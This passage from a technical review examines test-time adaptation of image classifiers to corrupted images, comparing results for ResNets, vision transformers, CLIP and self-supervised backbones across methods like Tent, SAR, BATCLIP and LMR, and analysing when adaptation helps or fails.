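They tuned fairly strictly, choosing the learning rate and number of epochs on the four corruptions reserved for tuning in ImageNet-C (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered saturation), then keeping those settings for the 15 test corruptions. This avoids oracle tuning, but it requires labels for some corrupted images, and speckle noise and Gaussian blur resemble several of the test corruptions.

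The Instagram network's gain didn't require a precise choice of learning rate or number of epochs. At the two lower learning rates tested, each loss improved the network after one, two, three and four epochs. At the highest rate, entropy minimization raised the mCE to 84.3 after four epochs. EfficientNet-L2 was more sensitive to the learning rate. On the corruptions used to tune it, robust pseudo-labeling lowered the mCE from 25.5 to 21.4 at the chosen rate but raised it to 58.2 at ten times that rate.

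The extra pretraining may even have made long adaptation safer. At a learning rate of 0.00025, entropy minimization lowered the ImageNet-only ResNeXt's mCE to 43.0 after one epoch, but the mCE had risen back to 46.7 by the fourth. The Instagram-pretrained network kept improving throughout.

### Exceptions to the claim that self-learning always helps

Rusak and colleagues conclude that self-learning helps almost regardless of architecture, model size or pretraining method, but their own results include an important exception. They adapted a ResNet-50 trained to imitate a larger member of BigTransfer, a family of group-normalized networks built around large-scale pretraining. Robust pseudo-labeling improved its mCE only from 55.0 to 54.4, and entropy minimization worsened it to 56.4. Entropy minimization had helped slightly on the corruptions used for tuning, so the settings chosen there didn't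 transfer.

The Instagram ResNeXt started at a similar mCE, 51.7, and improved by almost 11 points, so neither the baseline nor large-scale pretraining explains why the BigTransfer network gained less. Rusak and colleagues suspect that the normalization layers are responsible, and a smaller experiment supports this. On CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimization reduced a wide ResNet's error from 25.8% to 13.1% with BN, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% with GN. Still, SAR reduced a GN ResNet-50's error by 12.4 points in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, so the BigTransfer network might have gained more from another method.

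The study's one vision transformer improved a great deal, but it was a small ViT pretrained on ImageNet, so its result doesn't measure the effect of extra data. It had been pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method, and Rusak and colleagues adapted it by continuing DINO training on the corrupted images. Its mCE fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when they updated only scale-and-shift layers, and to 43.5 when they updated all weights. For the ResNet-50, updating all weights was worse than updating only the scales and shifts (51.5 against 48.9 on the tuning corruptions).

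Outside ImageNet-C, adaptation made EfficientNet-L2 much worse on one type of image. Rusak and colleagues adapted it to six styles of image, from photographs to quick drawings. Robust pseudo-labeling reduced its error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9%, but raised its error on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. They blame poor pseudo-labels, since the network's initial error was so high. That can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary ResNet-50 started with an even higher error on the same infographics, 89.6%, and improved to 85.1%. The difference in set-up might also matter, since EfficientNet-L2 kept its stored statistics and, because of limited memory, learned from batches of only eight images.

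### Do gains shrink with more data or larger models?

The absolute gain from learning shrinks as networks become stronger, but the proportional gain hardly changes. The table shows the gain from robust pseudo-labeling over re-estimation, or over the unadapted baseline for EfficientNet-L2.

| Network | mCE before learning | Points removed | Share of mCE removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 62.2 | 11.7 | 19% |
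| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 56.8 | 13.6 | 24% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.8 | 10.9 | 21% |
| EfficientNet-L2, JFT | 28.9 | 6.9 | 24% |

EfficientNet-L2 gains the fewest points mainly because it has the fewest errors to correct. After adaptation, it misclassifies 17.1% of corrupted images, compared with 11.6% of clean images without adaptation. Most of its improvement comes at severities 4 and 5, while the standard networks also improve considerably on milder corruptions. Adaptation may therefore help little when a strong pretrained classifier is used only on lightly corrupted images.

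Separating the effects of model size and data is harder. EfficientNet-L2 differs from the ResNeXt networks in size, data, architecture and training procedure, so its smaller absolute gain can't be attributed to any one of these. The two Instagram networks differ mainly in width, and re-estimation did worse on the wider one. For gradient learning, the better comparison is between Kojima and colleagues' base and large transformers. The larger network gained fewer points in both the AugReg and BeiT pairs, but its relative error reduction was clearly smaller only for AugReg.

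More recent experiments on ViT-Base suggest that pretraining on millions of images is not enough to remove the shift in average features. Murphy and colleagues identified the feature that changed most in each image when they corrupted it. Under reduced contrast, fewer than 20 of the 768 features accounted for the largest change in 95% of images. For every corruption, fewer than 50 features did so in 80% of images. This suggests a common shift that NEO can subtract, because the largest changes would have been spread across more features if each image had shifted in its own way.

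Murphy and colleagues describe their network only as pretrained on ImageNet, but its unadapted accuracy matches that of the AugReg ViT, which was pretrained on about 14 million images. The Instagram dataset is 250 times as large. If Schneider and colleagues are right that pretraining can remove the shift, doing so may take far more data than is used for a typical public ViT-Base. The difference between the two results could also come from the architecture or the adaptation method.

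## What does adaptation add to CLIP and self-supervised backbones?

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gains about 10 to 12 points of accuracy on severely corrupted images from the best recent adaptation methods. Most methods add far less, even though the standard transformer version of CLIP correctly classifies only about a quarter of these images without adaptation. CLIP's batch-normalized versions start even lower and gain almost nothing, so batch normalization and low initial accuracy are not enough to produce a large gain.

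### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training pulled the features of each image toward those of its caption. To classify, the text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" into a vector $t_k$ for each class $k$. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $z$, and the probability of each class depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

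$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\cos(t_k,z)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(t_j,z)/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is about 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose there are two classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "goldfish" and 0.28 to "axolotl". CLIP gives "goldfish" a probability of 88%. If a corruption swaps the two similarities, a change of only 0.02 in each, CLIP gives "axolotl" 88% instead.

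This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP does not train on labeled ImageNet images. CLIP's baseline depends partly on how the phrases are worded. In *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024) measured an ImageNet-C error of 75.5% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 with a single phrase. Averaging the text vectors of many handwritten phrases lowered the error to 73.8%, and adding descriptions written by a language model lowered it to 73.0%.

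### Batch normalization without the gain

CLIP also comes in ResNet versions with BN. When Döbler and colleagues replaced the stored BN statistics with those of each batch of 64 test images, the average error rose from 50.2% to 74.1% for the ResNet-50 and from 46.8% to 71.0% for the ResNet-101. Re-estimation was much more harmful here than for the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt networks, which only stopped benefiting from it.

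These averages are a poor measure of performance on corruptions, however, because ImageNet-C is the only corrupted dataset of the 17 in the study. The others include sketches, satellite photographs, flowers and aircraft. Even if re-estimation had lowered the ImageNet-C error by 13 points, as it does for an ordinary ResNet-50, the average would have moved by less than one point.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence with a benchmark called TTABC. One of the methods it evaluates, BATCLIP, updates the normalization layers of both encoders and tries to keep image and text features aligned. With CLIP's ResNet-50, BATCLIP lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 3.2% on corrupted images and from 58.2% to 36.4% on clean ImageNet photographs. Most methods that adapt BN layers also re-estimate their statistics, so this failure probably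 has the same cause, although BATCLIP's weight updates may have contributed.

Döbler and colleagues suggest that the cause is CLIP's much larger training batches and much broader training data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. A network trained with steady statistics from large batches may work poorly with the noisier statistics of 64 images. And if all the images in a batch are satellite photographs, re-estimation subtracts whatever they have in common, which CLIP may use to match them with text. The damage on clean ImageNet counts somewhat against the second explanation, because shuffled ImageNet batches contain many kinds of subjects. Re-estimating on larger test batches would easily test the first.

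They also point out that an ordinary ResNet-50 stops benefiting from re-estimation when corruptions are mixed. Mixing can explain why a gain disappears, but not a loss of 24 points.

The CLIP ResNet-50 fits poorly with the view that fragile BN networks gain the most from adaptation. It has BN, and its accuracy on corrupted images is 11.3%, compared with 18.0% for the usual ResNet-50. But its best result in TTABC is only 14.0%, from a method that changes neither the weights nor the BN statistics.

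### Older methods on CLIP's transformers

Because of these failures, Döbler and colleagues ran their main experiments on CLIP's vision transformers, which use LN. They froze the text encoder, treated the image-text similarities as ordinary class scores, and applied existing adaptation methods to the image encoder with the settings from the original papers. They presented the 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting the model. Of the two methods in the table not yet described, DeYO resembles SAR but also favors images whose predictions depend on the object's shape, and CMF is a variant of ROID that blends the adapted and source weights more flexibly.

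| ImageNet-C error | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 73.8% | 58.6% |
| Tent | 75.4% | 56.1% |
| DeYO | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| SAR | 70.0% | 54.9% |
| ETA | 69.1% | 53.8% |
| CMF | 66.1% | 50.6% |
| ROID | 65.7% | 51.4% |

The best method improves both CLIP networks by about 8 points. Tent harms the smaller network and helps the larger one, but nobody tuned its learning rate for CLIP, and Tent is very sensitive to the learning rate on other ViTs.

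### The TTABC benchmark

Huang, Chen and colleagues tested 23 methods designed for CLIP, at severity 5, and sorted them by what each one changes at test time.

Parameter-based methods, such as TPT and BATCLIP, change weights or other learned values by gradient descent. TPT makes 64 altered copies of an image and keeps the 10% with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the vectors for the words "a photo of a" to make the average prediction of those copies more confident, and resets the vectors before the next image.

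State-based methods don't change the weights but keep a memory of earlier test images. TDA stores the features of confidently classified images and compares each new image with them and with the text embeddings of the class names. Inference-based methods don't change the weights or keep a memory. ZERO, for instance, classifies altered copies of an image and takes a vote among the most confident predictions.

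| CLIP ViT-B/16, severity 5 | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 25.5% | – |
| Best parameter-based method (BATCLIP) | 30.9% | 5.4 |
| Best state-based method (ECALP) | 29.8% | 4.3 |
| Best inference-based method (CALIP) | 27.1% | 1.6 |

Seven of the 23 methods did worse than no adaptation, and only four gained more than three points. One of those four, PromptAlign, started from prompts already trained on labeled ImageNet images. Those prompts scored 27.6% without adaptation, so adaptation itself added only 1.2 points to reach PromptAlign's 28.8%.

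Two methods scored below 5%. R-TPT scored 4.5%, but this may not be a fair comparison, because R-TPT is a defense against adversarial attacks and its evaluation included images altered to fool the network. BCA, which updates its representation of each class from the model's own predictions, scored 3.9%. On Gaussian noise it scored 0.12%, about what random guessing gives with 1,000 classes.

Methods that rely on altered copies of an image also have a problem with noise that the averages don't show. TPT's overall accuracy is almost the same as the baseline's, but on the three noise corruptions TPT lowered accuracy from 13.6% to 9.4%, while BATCLIP raised it to 20.4%. Perhaps CLIP misclassifies all the copies of a noisy image in much the same way, so selecting the copies with the most confident predictions favors confident mistakes.

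#### Stronger updates or better ones?

Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether stronger updates help by increasing TPT's gradient steps per image from 1 to 20. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but the run took 15 times as long. For TPS, which shifts the text vectors directly, the same change added only 0.7 points. Using more altered copies of each image and filtering them by confidence helped TPT about as much as the extra steps did, and helped TPS far more. The researchers conclude that the quality of the evidence matters more than the amount of optimization.

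These tests used ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult but uncorrupted photographs, so they don't establish whether the same is true of corrupted images. A smaller comparison on ImageNet-C suggests that it is. Tent, SAR and DeYO all update normalization layers at the same learning rate, and differ mainly in which images they learn from and how heavily they weight each one. On CLIP's ViT-B/16 they reached 26.9%, 31.6% and 35.0%.

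BATCLIP is the best of the methods designed for CLIP in this benchmark, but SAR and DeYO, both designed for ordinary classifiers, beat it. DeYO's 9.5-point gain is uncertain, because DeYO gained only 2.5 points in the experiments of Döbler and colleagues, where it also finished behind SAR. The longer stream without resets may explain part of the difference.

### A low baseline and still a small gain

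Before adaptation, CLIP's ViT-B/16 classifies 25.5% of images correctly at severity 5, so a lack of room to improve can't explain why adaptation adds only five points. Its low baseline also shows that a lot of pretraining data doesn't guarantee high accuracy on corrupted images. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, while the AugReg ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture, was pretrained on about 14 million images and scores 55.5%.

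Adaptation has less room to improve CLIP than its error rate on corrupted images suggests, because CLIP also misclassifies a third of clean ImageNet photographs, and undoing a corruption would not fix those mistakes. Even so, adaptation still recovers a much smaller share of the lost accuracy for CLIP than for an ordinary ResNet-50. Corruption lowers CLIP's accuracy by 41.2 points, of which BATCLIP recovers 13% and DeYO 23%. The ResNet-50 loses about 58 points, and SHOT-IM recovered roughly 40% of them in Kojima and colleagues' experiments.

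### Newer methods and larger encoders

Adapting CLIP is difficult partly because entropy minimization can make its predictions more confident when the top class is wrong. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when CLIP misclassifies a corrupted image, the correct class is often only slightly behind the top class, and entropy minimization then pushes it further down. The paper's method, LMR, instead protects every class whose similarity to the image is within 0.03 of the top class's.

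LMR combines the scores of the protected classes into one score $s^+$, and those of the five strongest classes outside the group into another, $s^-$. It then updates the LN scales and shifts of the image encoder to reduce

$$\ell=\log\!\left(1+e^{\gamma-(s^+-s^-)}\right),$$

which is large when the protected group leads by less than the target $\gamma$. The target shrinks for classes that have already received many updates, so that a few favorites don't take over. LMR also lowers the scores of classes that CLIP has predicted too often. These are the accuracies at severity 5:

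| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Gain | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 24.52% | – | 39.55% | – |
| Tent | 25.15% | 0.6 | 42.76% | 3.2 |
| BATCLIP | 30.73% | 6.2 | 43.67% | 4.1 |
| ETA | 30.11% | 5.6 | 46.14% | 6.6 |
| LMR | 36.08% | 11.6 | 50.44% | 10.9 |

The larger encoder starts 15 points higher and gains about as much, and Tent and ETA help it more than the smaller one. A higher baseline doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain, at least between these two CLIP sizes. If only one improvement is possible, the larger encoder is the better choice, because it scores higher without adaptation than the smaller one does with LMR.

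Adaptation also helps when the phrases are better. With class descriptions from a language model, the ViT-B/16's baseline rose to 26.7% and LMR raised it further to 38.1%, almost the same gain as without the descriptions.

The unadapted ViT-B/16 scores a point lower here than in TTABC. Huang, Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-C accuracies for individual corruptions are all multiples of 0.02%, which suggests they used 5,000 images per corruption instead of 50,000. If so, LMR needs only about 80 batches to reach these gains.

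Some of the improvement comes from assuming that all classes are equally common. Correcting over-predicted classes, without updating any weights, raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy from 24.5% to 28.1%. Like NEO, this correction amounts to adding a constant to each class score. It pushes the average prediction toward equal use of all classes, which suits ImageNet-C because it has the same number of images of each class, but would not suit a camera that mostly records cars. The margin loss alone reached 33.3%, so most of the gain doesn't come from the explicit correction.

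### Self-supervised backbones

Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels or captions, so they have no classifier. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) built a simple one by averaging the features of the clean ImageNet training images in each class, then assigning each test image to the class with the most similar average. This requires labeled images but no further training. CLIP classifies the same way, except that it compares each image's features with those of a phrase for each class.

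They tested three self-supervised ViT-B/16 networks, DINO, MoCo and iBOT, and a supervised one. The corruptions came in sequence at severity 5.

| ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Unadapted error | Error with SAR | Error with AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.6% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 39.4% |
| DINO | 63.1% | 69.2% | 66.6% | 53.0% |
| MoCo | 60.0% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 69.5% |
| iBOT | 65.9% | 68.0% | 67.1% | 48.1% |

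SAR improved the supervised network by 10.6 points but the self-supervised ones by only 0.9 to 2.6, although these made more errors before adaptation. No other existing method did noticeably better on the self-supervised networks. All four networks have the same architecture and LN layers, so the difference must come from the training or the improvised classifier.

Han and colleagues blame the low accuracy of the self-supervised networks, which makes their predictions poor training targets. That seems incomplete, because Tent cuts the error of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 20 points or more even when it starts at 82%. Their observation that the self-supervised networks had a higher loss than the supervised one at the same entropy is more convincing. It means that confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct prediction in those networks, and methods like Tent and SAR depend on that sign.

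AWS, the paper's own method, relies less on individual predictions. It pulls together the features of images with the same predicted class and pushes apart those of images whose top candidate classes don't overlap. It also keeps the features close to those of the original network and lets the original and adapted networks learn from each other. With AWS, DINO gained 16.2 points, MoCo 7.0 and iBOT 19.9. The supervised network gained 16.4, so the benefit isn't specific to self-supervised training. The learning rate was chosen from four values for the self-supervised networks but fixed for the supervised one, which may slightly inflate the self-supervised gains.

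This fits the earlier result of Rusak and colleagues, who improved a small DINO network considerably by continuing its self-supervised training on corrupted images. These backbones can gain a lot from adaptation, but apparently not with the objectives that work on supervised classifiers.

### Joining CLIP and DINO

Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, use a self-supervised network to support CLIP. Their method, CDIM, passes each batch through both CLIP and a frozen DINO v2, a later version of DINO. DINO v2 can't read class names, so CDIM builds a DINO vector for each class from the batch itself:

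$$\tilde t_k\;\propto\;\sum_{i=1}^{B}(c_i\cdot t_k)\,d_i,$$

where $c_i$ and $d_i$ are the CLIP and DINO features of image $i$, and $B$ is the batch size. Images that CLIP finds more similar to "goldfish" count for more in the goldfish vector. CDIM averages the class scores from the two networks and then updates CLIP's normalization layers with a loss much like SHOT-IM's, which rewards confident predictions that vary across the batch. It leaves the least certain 5% of images out of the confidence term. Like LMR, it also corrects the scores of over-predicted classes.

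CLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 24.5% to 36.9%, a gain of 12.4 points and slightly more than LMR's. DINO's contribution to this is modest:

| CLIP ViT-B/16, severity 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unadapted | 24.5% |
| Tent | 25.2% |
| Tent with DINO v2 | 28.7% |
| New loss | 33.8% |
| New loss and class correction | 35.0% |
| New loss, class correction and DINO v2 | 36.9% |

Without DINO v2, the method still gains 10.5 points, so most of the gain comes from the loss, as it did when Kojima and colleagues replaced Tent with SHOT-IM on a ViT. The last 1.9 points come from adding DINO v2, a second pretrained network, so they aren't purely a gain from adaptation. A fair comparison would need a separate unadapted baseline for DINO v2.

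CLIP's overconfidence after adaptation shows why Tent does so poorly here. After Tent, CLIP's average confidence on corrupted images exceeded its accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and many of its wrong predictions had a probability above 95%. The full method reduced this calibration error to about 5 points.

CDIM's advantage is smaller when the model isn't reset between corruptions. It reaches 34.6%, compared with 34.1% for EATA, a 2022 method for ordinary classifiers. BATCLIP drops to 18.4%, well below unadapted CLIP, so its gain of five or six points depends on resetting the model for each corruption.

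Kim and colleagues also mixed all 15 corruptions into one stream. CLIP's ViT-L/14 improved from 39.6% to 46.9%, whereas re-estimating a BN ResNet-50's statistics gains essentially nothing on such a stream. The CLIP gain is smaller than the best gains with one corruption at a time, but it doesn't require the images in a batch to share a corruption.

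## Does training for corruption robustness leave less for adaptation to gain?

Robust training usually leaves less for adaptation to gain, but the robust network still finishes ahead. Re-estimating the BN statistics lowers mCE by 14.5 points for a plain ResNet-50 and by 8.2 points for one trained with two strong kinds of augmentation. After adaptation, the augmented network is 17 points ahead. How much of the gain remains also depends on the training method. A network trained with AugMix has an mCE 11 points lower than a plain one before adaptation, and gains almost as much from it.

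These comparisons vary the training but keep the architecture and normalization layer nearly fixed. They therefore separate the effect of the baseline from that of batch normalization better than comparing a ResNet with a transformer does.

### Eight versions of a ResNet-50

AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, to each training image and blends the results with the original. It also penalizes the network for predicting differently on different blends of the same image. *AugMix* (2019) leaves out operations that overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions. DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights. PixMix, which appears in a later experiment, blends training images with fractals and other intricate patterns.

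Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the batch-normalization statistics of ResNet-50s trained in several ways. Stylized ImageNet (SIN) adds copies of the training images repainted in the style of other pictures. Adversarial noise training (ANT) trains a noise generator alongside the classifier to find the noise that most reduces its accuracy. Assemble Net combines many training techniques and changes parts of the architecture.

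| ResNet-50 training | mCE before | mCE after | Reduction | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.7 | 62.2 | 14.5 | – |
| SIN | 69.3 | 59.5 | 9.8 | 36% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 14.3 | 98% |
| ANT | 63.4 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 65% |
| ANT and SIN | 60.7 | 53.6 | 7.1 | 54% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 | 11.0 | 79% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 8.2 | 73% |
| Assemble Net | 52.3 | 50.1 | 2.2 | 50% |

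The last column compares each network's lead over the plain ResNet-50 before and after both adapt. DeepAugment with AugMix leads by 23.1 points before and 16.8 after, so it keeps 73% of its lead. For Assemble Net, Schneider and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2, but their before and after scores differ by 2.2. They adapted the plain network on 50,000 images and the others on 4,096. This difference should matter little because the plain network gets nearly its full benefit from 512 images.

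Networks that start with a lower mCE tend to gain less from adaptation. In a linear fit to these eight networks, each point of lower starting mCE goes with a reduction about 0.4 points smaller, and starting mCE accounts for 61% of the variation in the gains. That share falls to 47% without Assemble Net, whose architecture differs. These figures are rough because there are so few networks.

A network's unadapted score only loosely predicts how much it gains from adaptation. AugMix and ANT start within two points of each other, but AugMix gains 4.5 points more. Adding SIN to ANT improves the unadapted score by 2.7 points but does not improve the adapted score. Assemble Net starts eight points ahead of DeepAugment but is slightly behind it after adaptation. The adapted score is therefore the better basis for choosing a network that will be adapted.

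In Schneider and colleagues' results, re-estimation still helps a robustly trained network, but the combined benefit is smaller than the sum of the two separate benefits. Robust training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the mCE by 23.1 points and re-estimation lowers it by 14.5, a sum of 37.6, but using both lowers it by only 31.3. Rusak and colleagues describe entropy minimization as "orthogonal" to robust training such as DeepAugment. Schneider and colleagues' results agree if that means only that adaptation still helps a robust network.

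#### AugMix needs more test images

AugMix's nearly full gain depends on having many test images. When Benz and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 32 images at a time, re-estimation lowered the mCE by 11.8 points for the plain network, 10.3 for AugMix and 6.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix.

Schneider and colleagues' results for different sample sizes are consistent with robustness training leaving less for adaptation to gain. With eight images and the best weighting of stored and new statistics, the plain network improved by 11.7 points and AugMix by 9.9. When the stored statistics got almost no weight ($N=1$), still with eight images, the plain network improved by 5.1 points and AugMix by only 0.3. Perhaps the stored statistics harm the AugMix network less, so noise in the new ones more easily cancels the benefit of replacing them.

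### Better source models and smaller gains

Zhao and colleagues reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. Better source models also perform better after adaptation, but adaptation adds little to source models that have been improved by augmentation.

For the first result, they saved copies of a ResNet-26 at different stages of ordinary training and adapted each one to CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with oracle tuning. Copies that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards, whether adapted with re-estimation, Tent, SHOT or T3A. SHOT sometimes made the poorly trained copies worse.

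For the second result, they trained the network under five policies: no augmentation, random crops and flips, crops and flips with Mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), AugMix, and PixMix. They again saved copies during training. AugMix and PixMix gave much better accuracy on corrupted images before adaptation, but adaptation improved that accuracy only a little. It improved accuracy far more for networks trained with no augmentation or with only crops and flips.

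A wide ResNet followed the same pattern, and so did a compact vision transformer adapted with SHOT. Since the transformer has no stored normalization statistics, outdated statistics can't be the only reason the gains from robust training and adaptation overlap. Zhao and colleagues show these results only as plots, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the ImageNet-C results.

Both conclusions can be true because final accuracy is the baseline plus the gain. It rises with the baseline as long as each extra point of baseline reduces the gain by less than one point. In the table of ResNet-50s the reduction is about 0.4 points of mCE, so a network that starts 10 points ahead would finish about six ahead. Zhao and colleagues found the same ordering, with fully trained AugMix and PixMix networks the most accurate after adaptation.

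They nevertheless conclude that good augmentation practice can hurt adaptation. This is misleading if the aim is an accurate classifier, because the robustly trained networks are still the most accurate after adaptation.

The saved copies also complicate the comparison, because an AugMix network that matches a plain one on corrupted images has probably had less training and does worse on clean images. Suppose both score 56% on corrupted images, but the plain network scores 92% on clean images and the AugMix network 75%. If adaptation recovers half of what each loses to corruption, the plain network gains 18 points and the AugMix network 9.5, even though adaptation works equally well on both.

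### Why do the benefits overlap?

One explanation is that robust training and adaptation fix the same errors. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on Gaussian noise moves the stored BN statistics toward those of noisy images, and they found that different kinds of noise shift the statistics in similar ways. If half of the training images were noisy, for instance, the stored means would already be halfway to the noisy-image means, and re-estimating them on noisy images would correct only half as much shift as in a plain network.

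This could explain why ANT gains less from adaptation than AugMix, which avoids operations resembling the test corruptions. It also fits the conclusion of *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) that matching BN statistics helps significantly with only a narrow set of shifts. If training already covers those shifts, re-estimating the statistics would add little. Comparing ANT's gain on noise with its gain on blur and weather would be a clear test. If the explanation is right, most of the lost gain should be on noise.

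SIN fits this explanation less well. Its repainted training images don't look much like noise or blur, yet it gains almost five points less than the plain network on ImageNet-C. The images resemble the paintings in ImageNet-R, so we would expect SIN to gain less there too, but re-estimation lowered its error by 4.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the plain network. Across seven of the ResNet-50s, gains on ImageNet-R ranged from 1.8 to 5.3 points with no clear relation to the baseline, and DeepAugment gained the most.

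Another explanation is that a robust network loses less accuracy to corruption, so adaptation has less to recover. This fits the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix well. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, that network's error on clean images is 24.2%, almost the same as the plain network's 23.9%. Corruption lowers the plain network's accuracy by 36.9 points and the robust network's by 17.7. Re-estimation recovers 31% of the plain network's loss and 36% of the robust network's, so the robust network's smaller gain doesn't mean that adaptation works less well on it.

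Results from a single network suggest the same. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) adapted one wide ResNet to every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting from the same weights each time.

| Severity | Unadapted accuracy | Gain from re-estimation | Gain from Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 7.0 | 7.8 |
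| 3 | 74.9% | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 15.7 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 23.1 | 24.9 |

Tent's gain is six times as large at the highest severity as at the lowest. On a few mild corruptions where the network already scored 90% or more, adaptation slightly lowered its accuracy. Differences in training or features can't explain any of this, because every test starts from the same source weights. However, a milder corruption both leaves fewer errors to fix and shifts the activations less, and this experiment can't separate these two explanations for the smaller gain.

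The ceiling can't explain why AugMix gains more than ANT from almost the same baseline. It also can't easily explain why Assemble Net, which starts about level with DeepAugment and AugMix, improves by only about a quarter as much.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that how well a network adapts depends on the properties of its features, and they favor this explanation. Among the ResNet-50s, Assemble Net is the best candidate for such an effect, but its altered architecture might be responsible instead. The evidence for the other recipes is weak. All seven robust networks stay ahead of the plain network after adaptation, whereas we would expect them to fall behind if robust training generally produced features that adaptation couldn't use.

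### Recent training methods

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer test. Its method, S&D, changes the filters in the network's first stage early in training. It measures how much each filter's output changes when the input is corrupted, keeps the more stable half, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or otherwise rearranged copies of the stable ones.

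Without adaptation, S&D raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%. Much less of this advantage remained after adaptation at severity 5:

| Adaptation method | Standard training | With S&D | Advantage of S&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation | 31.5% | 31.9% | 0.4 |
| EATA | 42.1% | 42.6% | 0.5 |
| SAR | 37.8% | 38.6% | 0.8 |
| Tent | 37.3% | 38.3% | 1.0 |
| AdaContrast | 34.9% | 38.1% | 3.2 |

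AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with self-supervised learning on the test images. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested eight methods and found that S&D's advantage averaged 1.3 points across them. They present this as evidence that S&D works well alongside adaptation. S&D does help with every method, but most of the 3.5-point advantage seems to disappear, which also suggests that S&D and adaptation overlap.

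The comparison is rough because the 3.5 points are an average over all severities. S&D also lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 74.5%, which may explain some of the missing benefit. An overlap is still plausible because S&D stabilizes the first stage of the network, and Schneider and colleagues found some of the largest shifts in BN statistics in early layers.

Modern training recipes, with stronger augmentation and better optimization, also improve performance before adaptation. Yang, Shi and colleagues report an unadapted mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained this way, about ten points better than with the usual weights. But their adaptation results appear to come from the standard recipe, because their 31.5% after re-estimation matches what other researchers found for the usual ResNet-50. The results therefore don't show how much of its adaptation gain a BN ResNet-50 keeps when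 trained with a modern recipe.

Adaptation can still improve accuracy when the source model was trained with the same augmentations used at test time. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) introduces TACT, which uses augmented copies of the input to identify features that are irrelevant to the label and reduce their influence. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, TACT raised accuracy from 74.1% to 77.3% even though the source model had trained on the same kinds of augmented images. Camelyon17 tests natural differences between hospitals, so the result may not carry over to artificial corruptions.

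Heavy augmentation in training might even help some adaptation methods. *MEMO* (2021) describes a method that adapts to a single image by making predictions on altered copies of it more consistent and confident. The paper conjectures that using AugMix to make those copies may help more when the network was trained on heavily augmented images. This is plausible because such a network is more likely to classify the copies correctly.

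## When does adaptation make a model worse, and does the normalization layer decide it?

The normalization layer explains only some of the failures. Batch-normalized networks fail when images arrive class by class or one at a time, because the statistics of such batches are misleading. Networks with group or layer normalization avoid that problem, but entropy minimization can make any of these networks collapse. Whether they collapse depends at least as much on the method, the learning rate and the length of the stream as on the normalization layer.

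### Tent on three difficult streams

Niu and colleagues ran Tent on their three public networks under three harder conditions, all at severity 5. In the first, images arrive in class order, so a batch of 64 contains only one or two classes. In the second, the stream mixes all 15 corruptions in random order. In the third, images arrive one at a time.

| Accuracy | Unadapted | Tent, classes in order | Tent, mixed corruptions | Tent, single images |
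|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | 18.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, GN | 30.6% | 22.0% | 13.4% | 21.5% |
| ViT-Base, LN | 29.9% | 47.3% | 16.5% | 47.7% |

The BN network fails on every stream, while the ViT fails only on mixed corruptions. The ViT's gains may be inflated, because its 29.9% baseline is the doubtful one discussed earlier.

Test images sorted by class harm a BN network because re-estimating the normalization statistics on a batch of 64 goldfish images also removes the features that identify a goldfish. Very small batches harm it because their statistics are noisy. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues, 2023) found that Tent's accuracy on a BN ResNet-50 held steady down to batches of 32, then fell to 5.5% with batches of two and 0.14% with single images.

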